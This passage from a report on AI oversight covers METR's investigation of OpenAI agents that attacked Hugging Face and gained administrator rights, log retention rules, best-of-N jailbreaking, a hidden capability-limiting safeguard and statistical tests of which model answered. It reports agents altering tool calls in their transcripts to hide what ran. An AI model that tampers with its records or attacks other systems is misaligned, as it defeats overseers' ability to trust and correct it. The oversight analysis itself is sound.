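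The choice of transcripts also affected what METR could learn. OpenAI first provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way can't show how many agents used the message board without attacking anyone. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the board, some of which were also in the first set. From these, METR learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, not a stage in one of the agents' projects as it had thought.

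METR also found that agents had altered tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that the transcripts did not show what had really run. All the cases it found were small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out larger changes, because skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. The agents showed little tendency to alter their reasoning, so the reasoning was a useful check on the rest of the record.

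#### What METR could not settle

| Question | Why it remained open |
|---|---|
| Did agents edit or delete messages on the board? | OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thought major changes unlikely. |
| Why did many agents stop at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July? | METR suspected an outside process but couldn't identify it. |
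| What was in the missing records? | METR had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and most transcripts lacked a small part. |
| Would the main model do worse in other circumstances? | This was outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI had deactivated the model, so METR couldn't test it. |
| Would OpenAI's normal safeguards have prevented the attack? | This was also outside the scope, though METR thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions. |

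The first three questions remained open because of problems with the records, and better logging might have answered them. The last two depended on what OpenAI let METR investigate. OpenAI says its own later tests show that its normal safeguards would have prevented the incident, but METR did not check those tests. The scope of METR's investigation also excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

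OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that, apart from the cuts it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admits that some of its wording was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its findings, which are easier to judge because it disclosed these terms.

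Another weakness of the analysis was its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The team used Sol because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Sol wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team missed for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. METR found no case of Sol lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Checking a sample with a model from another developer would have helped, although OpenAI might not want to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem.

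#### Keeping records that an agent cannot change

A company with a single agent can easily avoid some of these problems by copying each event to a place that the agent has no permission to change and recording the time of every action. METR's transcripts had only approximate start and end times, so METR had to reconstruct the other times and check its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

The system an agent connects to can provide a second record of what the agent did. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show them losing it at that time. Because the two records agree, they are stronger evidence together than either would be alone. The law firm could likewise compare its agent's session log with the mail server's log, which records every email the server handles, whatever the agent's transcript shows.

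Websites often can't make this comparison because they don't know which visitors are agents. Six of the 30 agents in the Index present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to every web request, which lets the receiving site verify where the request came from.

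## Deciding what to log, for how long and for whom

OpenAI had kept records of its agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so METR could work out why they attacked Hugging Face. Most customers' requests leave a less detailed record, and some leave almost none. Anyone choosing an interface should first find out what it records, who can read the record, and when the provider deletes it.

### What a useful record holds

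Suppose the law firm's agent emails a contract to the wrong Lee and the client complains. The firm needs to know who asked for the email, what the agent read, which tool it called and whether anybody approved the call. To test whether the mistake would happen again, it also needs the exact model version and the system prompt.

| Item | Interfaces that produce it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and time | All five | Provider; customer for requests its own software sends |
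| Exact model version | All five; a fine-tuned copy also has a training file and job settings | Provider; customer knows which model it asked for |
| System prompt | All five, though raw completion mixes it with the input | Provider and customer |
| Input and output | All five | Provider and customer |
| Reasoning | Any interface to a reasoning model | Provider; customer may have only a summary or an encrypted block |
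| Tool calls | Chat and batch endpoints, hosted agents, sandboxes | Provider and customer |
| Tool results | The same | Whoever runs the tool; provider gets what goes back to the model |
| Classifier scores | All five | Provider; customer sees at most a refusal |
| Human interventions | Mainly hosted agents and sandboxes | Customer for its approvals; provider for its reviewers' actions |

The provider's record identifies an account but may not identify the person using it. If forty lawyers at a firm share one account, only the firm's software can record which of them sent a request, so the firm should keep its own log with a label for each user.

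Customers can't always get missing records from the provider later. Anthropic offers a Compliance API for reviewing how an organisation uses Claude, but customers of its developer platform get activity records without the prompts or answers. Google now gives developers more by default. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, projects created since 26 October 2026 log ordinary Gemini API calls for the developer. This log is separate from any log Google keeps to look for misuse.

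### How long providers keep it

A provider may keep two copies of a request, one to run the product (for example, to hold batch answers until the customer collects them) and one to look for misuse. OpenAI calls the second kind abuse monitoring logs. They can contain prompts, answers and classifier results, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. Deleting an agent's session may not delete this second copy.

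Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists retention periods by feature, and *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the company's general 30-day limit. Google's rules depend on the service. The Gemini API keeps prompts and answers for 55 days to detect misuse, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google Cloud, its service for larger companies, may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. The figures for Google's consumer app are less certain because they come from a third-party summary, BAA Atlas' *Does Google Gemini train on your data?*.

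| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | No zero retention on consumer plans | Business chats follow the organisation's setting; no zero retention on consumer plans | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats a reviewer has seen |
| API | Up to 30 days for misuse checks; the Responses API also stores answers for 30 days by default | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for Fable and Mythos models | Gemini API 55 days; Google Cloud up to 90 days for suspicious prompts |
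| Batch | Up to 30 days for misuse checks; job data until deleted | 29 days | No separate period listed |
| Hosted agents | Up to 30 days for misuse checks; sessions until deleted | Sessions until deleted | 7 days for Deep Research on Google Cloud |
| Flagged content | Longer if needed to prevent harm | Up to 2 years | Up to 90 days on Google Cloud |

Customers can shorten some of these periods. Google's Interactions API stores conversations so that they can continue later, and paying users can choose to keep them for 7, 14, 28 or 55 days, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026).

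Zero data retention has many exceptions. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, it doesn't cover batch jobs or provider-hosted agents. Anthropic doesn't automatically block every excluded feature, so a developer could start using one without noticing that zero data retention doesn't apply to it. OpenAI also keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them.

A zero-retention agreement with a model's developer may not apply when the customer uses the model on another company's platform. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, a firm that has such an agreement with OpenAI needs separate approval to use OpenAI's flagship models on Google Cloud without logging. Until the firm gets that approval, Google stores the firm's prompts and the models' answers in the United States for up to 30 days.

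### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both. If an account doesn't allow retention, the API returns an error. A customer with a zero-retention contract can turn retention on for one workspace, a separately managed part of its account, and leave it off in the others. The rule changed nothing for consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored chats on those plans.

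Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies retention on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, at least one of 300 will probably succeed. A system that deletes each request as soon as it has answered could not detect the series.

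That example supports keeping text for a day or two, since an attacker can send 300 variations in an hour. The case for keeping it for a month depends more on Anthropic's other examples, espionage and extortion campaigns, which can develop slowly.

Anthropic says its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read a conversation if, for example, Anthropic's software flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each time they do.

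Customers objected anyway to the rule, which was meant to help Anthropic monitor them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode zero-retention agreements that companies had already negotiated. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cites Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule. According to the same article, many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, also declined because it would have had to expose its private test questions, so the public lost an independent test of the model.

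Customers who refused retention could use Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic had kept cybersecurity tasks out of its training and considered it less dangerous than Fable 5 in biology and chemistry. The line between the two models can look arbitrary if they are compared by general ability, which is a poor guide to misuse. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a general index of ability, against 60 for Fable 5.

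### Keeping the text with the customer

On 1 September, Anthropic relaxed the rule for some businesses. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the text in the customer's own cloud account while Anthropic's software searches it for misuse. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until the system is ready for them. The original rule still applies to everyone else.

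OpenAI had previewed a similar system two weeks earlier in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide to the terms by the consultancy Convective, OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September. It writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage only if a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, and the customer must keep that record for 30 days.

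| Arrangement | Where the text stays | What the provider's staff can see | Who investigates an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | No review by Anthropic's staff required | Customer |
| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing with zero retention | On infrastructure the customer controls | The category and severity of an alert | Customer, though OpenAI decides whether to act against the account |

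Customers can also hold the encryption keys. Anthropic says the customer's cloud audit log records every operation Anthropic performs with such a key, so the customer can see when Anthropic decrypts the customer's data. The provider's software still has to read the text to check it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design when it announced these systems.

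The arrangement also limits what customers can use. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with zero retention, Anthropic's batch endpoint rejects new jobs and its hosted agents don't run. With the Fable models, a customer-held key turns off strict mode, which Anthropic recommends as a replacement for forced tool calls.

Customers who use Claude through a cloud company should ask exactly what that company passes on. Anthropic says the retained text stays in the cloud company's environment. But in June, AWS made Fable 5 available only to customers who agreed to let AWS share data with the model's provider, and Google Cloud has a similar condition for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

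Before Anthropic announced its new system, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the evidence and the provider to keep the alert. Leaving the evidence with the customer works well if an outsider has stolen the customer's login, but badly if the customer is misusing the model, because an investigator then has to get the evidence from the suspect.

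### Six weeks of misuse

Suppose an intruder steals the law firm's API key and uses it ten times a day for six weeks. In the first two weeks, the intruder has the model summarise stolen invoices. In the next two, it rewrites letters in the style of one of the partners. In the last two, it drafts notices telling clients that the firm's bank details have changed. A client who has lost money complains on day 50, and the provider stops deleting the account's records that day.

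The firm's own log is no help, because the intruder's requests never passed through the firm's software. The investigator depends on what the provider kept or stored for the firm:

| Retention | Text left on day 50 | What an investigator can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | From billing records, that someone used the key, roughly when and how much |
| 30 days | Days 21 to 42, or 220 of 420 requests | Part of the imitation stage and every bank notice, so the firm can warn the clients named, but not which invoices the intruder had |
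| 180 days | All 420 requests | The whole scheme, including the stolen invoices, which may show how the intruder got in |

If the provider keeps text for R days and the investigation starts on day D, only text from requests made after day D - R remains. If a complaint on day 72 starts the investigation, a provider with 30-day retention would already have deleted the text of all requests made by day 42, while one with 180-day retention would keep even the text from day 1 until day 181.

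Flagging can change this, because Anthropic could have kept a session for up to two years if a classifier had flagged it in the first week. Sampling helps less. A system like OpenAI's that saved one exchange in 20 and flagged nothing would have saved about 21 of the intruder's requests, and about 11 of those would remain on day 50.

Keeping logs for 30 days is more useful for catching a scheme in progress than for investigating it later. On day 30, monitoring software could compare the first bank notices with the stolen invoices from day 1, but by day 50 those invoices will have been deleted.

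Longer retention also keeps more of everyone else's text. If the firm sends 1,000 requests a day, the provider holds 30,000 of them at any time under the shorter period and 180,000 under the longer one, so an intruder could take six times as much.

A provider could keep the text for 30 days, then keep only the account, time, network address, model version and classifier results for another 150 days. In this case, the smaller record would show that somebody had been using the firm's key from an unfamiliar address since day 1. It wouldn't show what they used the key for, but the firm would know when the theft happened and could search its own systems for that date.

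### Studying logs without reading them one by one

No staff could read millions of conversations, and most customers wouldn't want them to. Software can instead look for patterns and show staff only the results.

One method compares short overlapping runs of words, called shingles. Google Cloud may create "anonymized shingles" from the logs of a version of Gemini 4 Argon that is more permissive about cybersecurity. It doesn't explain how it compares them, but a standard measure for two sets of shingles A and B is

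J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number they share divided by the number of different shingles in both. "Please send the invoice today" and "Please send the invoice tomorrow" each contain three runs of three words. They share two, and there are four different runs in all, so J = 0.5. This works well for finding an attacker who changes a word or two each time, and badly for one who rewrites the whole request. Shingles aren't necessarily anonymous either, because three words are enough to hold somebody's full name.

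Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by meaning. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Clio*:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small.
4. A model checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them.

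The team tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts writing spam to influence search engines. The network was hard to recognise from any one conversation.

The 94% figure measures how well Clio sorts topics, so it doesn't show what share of misuse Clio would find. Real conversations are also messier than artificial ones. The minimum group size, which protects privacy, can hide a lone offender. Clio would probably put the law firm's intruder in a large, harmless group such as "drafting business letters". This makes Clio better for learning what many people are doing than for investigating one of them. It also needs access to the text, so it can't analyse conversations that the provider has deleted.

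### The case for keeping less

A court can order a provider to keep logs beyond its normal retention period. In 2025, the court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had said whether a lawsuit against it could reach logs on a customer's own servers.

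Stored text can also leak. The encrypted reasoning blocks that developers published by accident contained passwords, and an ordinary log of an agent's work may contain many more. Restricting which employees can read a log makes snooping harder, but it doesn't protect the log from a court order, and a thief may get around the restrictions.

Some of the records kept longest are for employers. Anthropic's Compliance API keeps transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for six years unless the organisation sets another period. Anthropic requires 30 days for detecting dangerous misuse. A bank may need such a long record for its regulators, but a manager can also use it to look up what an employee asked years ago. Employers should tell staff about the record and choose a shorter period if they have no specific reason for six years.

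The safety argument for keeping logs is strongest for models that could help someone cause serious harm and for agents that act without supervision, but weak for a small model that only summarises contracts. Anthropic's rule roughly follows this distinction, which makes it easier to defend than a single retention period for every model. Customers who need more privacy can use a less capable model if it is good enough for their work.

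### Legal duties to keep logs

The law will require some organisations to keep logs. The main rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024 and apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many systems for choosing job applicants, judging creditworthiness, marking students, running critical infrastructure, policing, and handling asylum claims. A law firm would normally be covered if it used a model to rank job applicants, but not if it used the same model only to summarise contracts.

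The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market under their own name, and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on Claude, that company is normally the tool's provider, although Anthropic runs the model.

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The tool's provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
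| 19 | The tool's provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month period for keeping logs. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most uses it doesn't list what the logs must contain. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result. The Article doesn't specifically require logging prompts or reasoning traces, so a company could keep a log for six months and still be unable to explain a decision.

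A model provider's 30-day retention period is also too short for these duties. If a rejected applicant complains after four months, Anthropic or OpenAI will usually have deleted its copy of the logs. The software company and the employer therefore need to save their own records from the first day, including the model version and the system prompt.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A company choosing an interface in December 2026 has about a year to set up logging for the first group of uses.

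## Checking which model answered

A log that includes the model version usually just copies a name from the provider's response. The name identifies the product that answered, but the provider can change almost everything behind it without changing the name. A test result is useful only if people are using the same model that was tested.

### What can change under one name

Providers update their models and the software that runs them. They may compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization), which saves memory but slightly changes the answers. When demand is high, they may route some requests to a different version. Editing a hidden system prompt or a classifier changes the product but not the weights.

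Some of these changes are accidents. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. At their worst, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet went undetected for weeks. In the same year, the version of Grok on X ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions. Other changes are deliberate. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different one with twice as many parameters. It announced the change in a public changelog, but customers who didn't read that could easily have missed the switch.

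Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four open-weight models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right. A system prompt telling them they were Llama, from Meta, often made them give the wrong family too.

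### One name, several models: Claude Fable 5

When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the result depends on where the request came from. Anthropic's system card describes four cases:

| Where the request arrives | What happens | What the customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps | The latest Opus model answers | A notice naming that model |
| Developer API, by default | Nobody answers | A refusal with a category, such as cybersecurity |
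| Developer API with fallback turned on | A designated fallback model answers | A record of the fallback in the response |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the customer can't turn this off | An event in the session history |

In the last three cases, users depend on the customer to pass the information on. If the law firm's software displays only the text of the answer, the firm's lawyers will think Fable wrote something that came from Opus. The fallback model can also change. Anthropic later began sending blocked biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 but kept sending blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

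Fallback makes test results harder to interpret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and they scored almost the same on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering (80.0% and 80.3%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%, but in 20.9% of Fable's trials the older Opus 4.8 took over after a safety refusal. On cybersecurity tasks, Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because Opus produced much of the output. That result accurately describes the product but understates the hacking ability of Fable's weights.

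### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier language models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026) preserves the safeguard's original description, which Anthropic replaced in the system card two days later.

| | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests covered | Frontier model development, such as training infrastructure and chip design | The same |
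| Response | Fable 5 answered, but less effectively | Anthropic blocks the request, and an Opus model may answer |
| Method | Changing the prompt, adjusting the model's activations, or adding a small set of trained weights | A classifier that triggers a refusal or fallback |
| Notice to the user | None | A notice in the apps, or a reason for the refusal in the API |
| Expected reach | About 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations | No estimate in the new description |

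Anthropic disclosed the original safeguard in a paragraph of a 319-page document, where it also wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". People could therefore learn that the policy existed, but not whether it had affected a particular answer.

Researchers objected within hours. Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) that the critics included safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. On 10 June, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. It kept the restriction itself, though Willison would have preferred that it be dropped.

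In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a company needs more time to make it robust. Keeping the safeguard invisible let Anthropic target it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms. This is a real trade-off, and Anthropic warned that users might see more wrongly blocked requests once the safeguard was visible.

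A hidden safeguard does more damage to research than visible refusals do. Suppose a researcher gives Fable 200 tasks about training infrastructure, and the safeguard affects 50 of them. With visible refusals, the researcher can report 150 answers and 50 blocked requests. With the original hidden safeguard, the researcher would have 200 answers, 50 of them deliberately weakened, and might conclude that the model was bad at the work. An overseer testing whether Fable could speed up AI development would have underestimated it for the same reason.

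Outsiders would have had little chance of finding the safeguard by random testing. It affected 0.03% of traffic, so a random sample would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer. The tester would then have to recognise that the answer was weaker than it should be, without an unrestricted version to compare it with.

### Comparing two sets of answers

A statistical test can detect broader changes. Suppose the law firm buys access to a model through a reseller and wants to check that it is getting the right one:

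1. The firm chooses some prompts and fixes the settings.
2. It sends each prompt many times to a reference it trusts, such as the developer's own API, and to the reseller.
3. It calculates a single number for the distance between the two sets of answers.
4. It works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large if both sets came from the same model.

For example, the firm might ask each service 100 times to choose red, blue or green. Models tend to choose one colour more often than the others, and that colour differs between models.

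| Answer | Reference | Reseller | Expected from each if the models are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| Blue | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Green | 10 | 25 | 17.5 |

The expected numbers are the averages of the two columns. A standard measure of distance, the chi-squared statistic, adds up the squared gaps between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

χ² = Σ (observed - expected)² / expected

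Red contributes 2 × 7.5²/52.5, or about 2.1. Blue contributes nothing, and green contributes 2 × 7.5²/17.5, or about 6.4. The total is about 8.6.

To see how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, the firm could write all 200 answers on cards, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of 100 and recalculate the distance. Over thousands of shuffles, about 14 in every 1,000 would give a distance of 8.6 or more. This share, called the p-value, is 0.014, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the firm has good evidence that the services differ.

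Fewer answers give weaker evidence. With 20 answers from each service in the same proportions, the distance would be 1.7, and chance would produce one that large about 42% of the time. Mixing models also makes the difference harder to detect. If the reseller used the substitute for only a fifth of requests, its typical counts would be 57, 30 and 13. The firm would then need about 1,800 answers from each service, instead of 100, to get evidence as strong as before.

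### Testing commercial services

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, extended this method to longer text, where two answers are almost never identical. They asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens, then counted how many positions in two continuations matched. Their distance is

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) - 2 × S(reference, service),

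where S is the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt. If answers from the same source match at 12% of positions and answers from different sources at 9%, then D = 0.12 + 0.12 - 0.18 = 0.06. If the two sources are the same model, D should be close to zero.

The team first tried the test on models that it had compressed or watermarked (altered so that software could later recognise their text). With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate was 77.4%. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was unrelated to the test passages.

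In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than $1. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an unrelated model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

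A flag shows only that the answers differ. The company might have cheated, but it might also have compressed the model, set it up incorrectly or applied a setting differently. A changed model can also pass the test. When Cai and colleagues tried the method on smaller models compressed to 8 bits, it caught the change in fewer than 20% of trials. They also trained software to recognise compressed models by their writing style, but it did no better than guessing.

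People who have the reference model's weights can use stronger tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each answer from a service against many from a local copy, using the copy's token probabilities. If the models match, every rank should be equally common. In *DiFR* (2025), the service and the checker share the random seed used to pick tokens. Matching models should then produce nearly the same text, so the checker can compare individual answers instead of averages.

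### Watching for changes over time

Someone can also compare a service's current answers with its past ones. This can reveal an unannounced change even in a closed model, if the test is cheap enough to repeat often.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect changes to the model behind an API. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider's machines process other people's requests at the same time, so the team compared averages. In tests on open models that the team had altered, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

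The team monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. It found none in the 19 endpoints from OpenAI, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't alter its fixed versions. Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models, so publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that a hosting company will serve them unaltered. The team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

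Providers have withdrawn log-probabilities from many of their strongest models, so this method can't be used everywhere. The 2026 paper by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues describes an alternative, B3IT, that needs only the answers. At a temperature of zero, a model should always pick its most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are so close to tied that the answer varies. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, and then one of the answers stops appearing.

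The team found these prompts by sending each candidate three times and keeping those that produced different answers. It then monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five prompts each, and detected eight lasting changes. One of them matched Together AI's redirect of the Mistral model. In tests on deliberately altered models, B3IT scored 0.90 out of 1 (0.5 is chance), with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year.

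However, B3IT works best at a temperature of zero, and many of the newest closed models don't let customers choose the temperature. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a less specialised approach that sends one fixed set of ordinary prompts to every endpoint. The monitor adds up evidence as the answers arrive, so it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

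### Checking a reseller of closed models

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use simple choices like the colour question to check resellers. They tested 16 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, and used the developer's official API as the reference for closed models. For each model, they collected 1,000 reference answers to each of five prompts. An audit then needed only 50 answers per prompt from the reseller, or 250 in total.

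For the four models in the cost analysis, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5% of the time, averaged across the 16 models that might be answering. In simulations, the method could also identify the substitute and estimate how often the reseller used it. When half the requests went to a substitute, the estimate was typically off by about six percentage points with 250 answers and about three with 1,000.

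These audits are cheap enough for almost any customer, but they can raise false alarms. At the 5% threshold the team used, a customer who audited an honest reseller every week should expect two or three false alarms a year. Harmless settings can cause many more. When the team asked the genuine DeepSeek Flash model to answer in a particular format or style, the test flagged it at least 99% of the time. A customer should ask the reseller about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

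### Where these tests fail

Overseers are limited mainly because nobody outside the company has an independent copy of a closed model. The law firm can compare a reseller with Anthropic's API, or that API with its own earlier answers, but it can't check whether the API has ever served the model described in Anthropic's system card. If Anthropic had served another model from the first day, every later comparison would still show a match.

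A dishonest service could also recognise the test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. A request for a random colour repeated 50 times, or a single letter sent every hour, is easy to spot. The firm could make its test harder to recognise by using prompts from its own ordinary work and spreading them over several weeks. It would then need more answers, because long, varied text is harder to compare than a choice of three colours.

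Providers can obstruct tests without meaning to deceive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. This made one-token tests of GPT-4.1 impossible through OpenRouter, although they still worked on OpenAI's own API.

Even an honest pass applies only to the prompts tested. Fable 5's hidden safeguard would probably have left answers about colours and Wikipedia unchanged. An overseer who suspects a restriction in one subject has to test the model on that subject, preferably comparing its answers with those of a copy without the restriction.

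### Stronger proof from the provider

Providers could offer better evidence than a name. The three main options differ greatly in what they prove and what they cost:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves uncertain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed version identifier | That the provider claimed a particular version had answered | Whether the claim was true | Almost nothing |
| Secure hardware | That particular software and weights were running on a particular machine | Whether the hardware has flaws, and what happened outside it | Special hardware and some loss of speed |
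| Cryptographic proof | That the answer came from a particular set of weights | Whether those are the weights someone tested | Minutes of computing per answer |

To create a signed identifier, the provider would calculate a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes if even one digit of the file changes. The provider would use a secret key to sign the hash together with the answer. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but an auditor who had examined them could record the hash and check for it in later answers. If the provider lied, the customer would have a signed record that the provider couldn't disown. This makes lying riskier, which may be enough for most commercial disputes.

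A useful identifier for the model that answered would cover the main weights file, the system prompt, any added weights, the classifiers and the software that runs them. The methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5's hidden safeguard could all have worked without changing the main weights file, so a hash of that file alone would have stayed the same.

Secure hardware reduces the need to trust the provider. A protected part of the machine measures the software and weights as they load, then signs the result with a key from the chip's manufacturer. Cai and colleagues consider this more practical than cryptographic proofs because it slows the model less, but it works only if the provider installs suitable machines and agrees to use them. This kind of hardware can also protect a model's weights while outside researchers study the model.

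A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique, could in principle let a provider prove which weights produced an answer without revealing them. These proofs have become faster but are still slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that by 2024 a newer system needed several minutes for a language model with 13 billion parameters. At five minutes per proof, a service that answered a million requests a day would need about 3,500 machines for the proofs alone. Proofs for a larger model would take longer.

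Another method, TOPLOC, uses far fewer computing resources. The provider returns a compact code based on the model's internal calculations, and the code is designed to tolerate small differences in those calculations between machines. The provider still has to cooperate, and a checker needs the model's weights to repeat the calculations.

Providers could also reduce the computing needed for full proofs by proving only a random sample of answers. With a million answers a day, proving one in 1,000 at five minutes each would keep about four machines busy. If the provider had used a substitute for 1% of requests, the chance that none of the 1,000 sampled answers came from the substitute would be less than one in 20,000. The provider would have to sign every answer before an outsider chose the sample. Otherwise, it could run the right model only for the answers it knew it would have to prove.

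## Arranging access for outside researchers

Outside researchers can prevent some of these problems by agreeing on terms with the provider before a study starts. If the provider promises to keep one version of a model running for six months and discloses which filters are on, the researcher knows which system the results apply to. Without an agreement, the study depends on an ordinary customer account, which the provider can restrict or close.

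### What researchers said they needed

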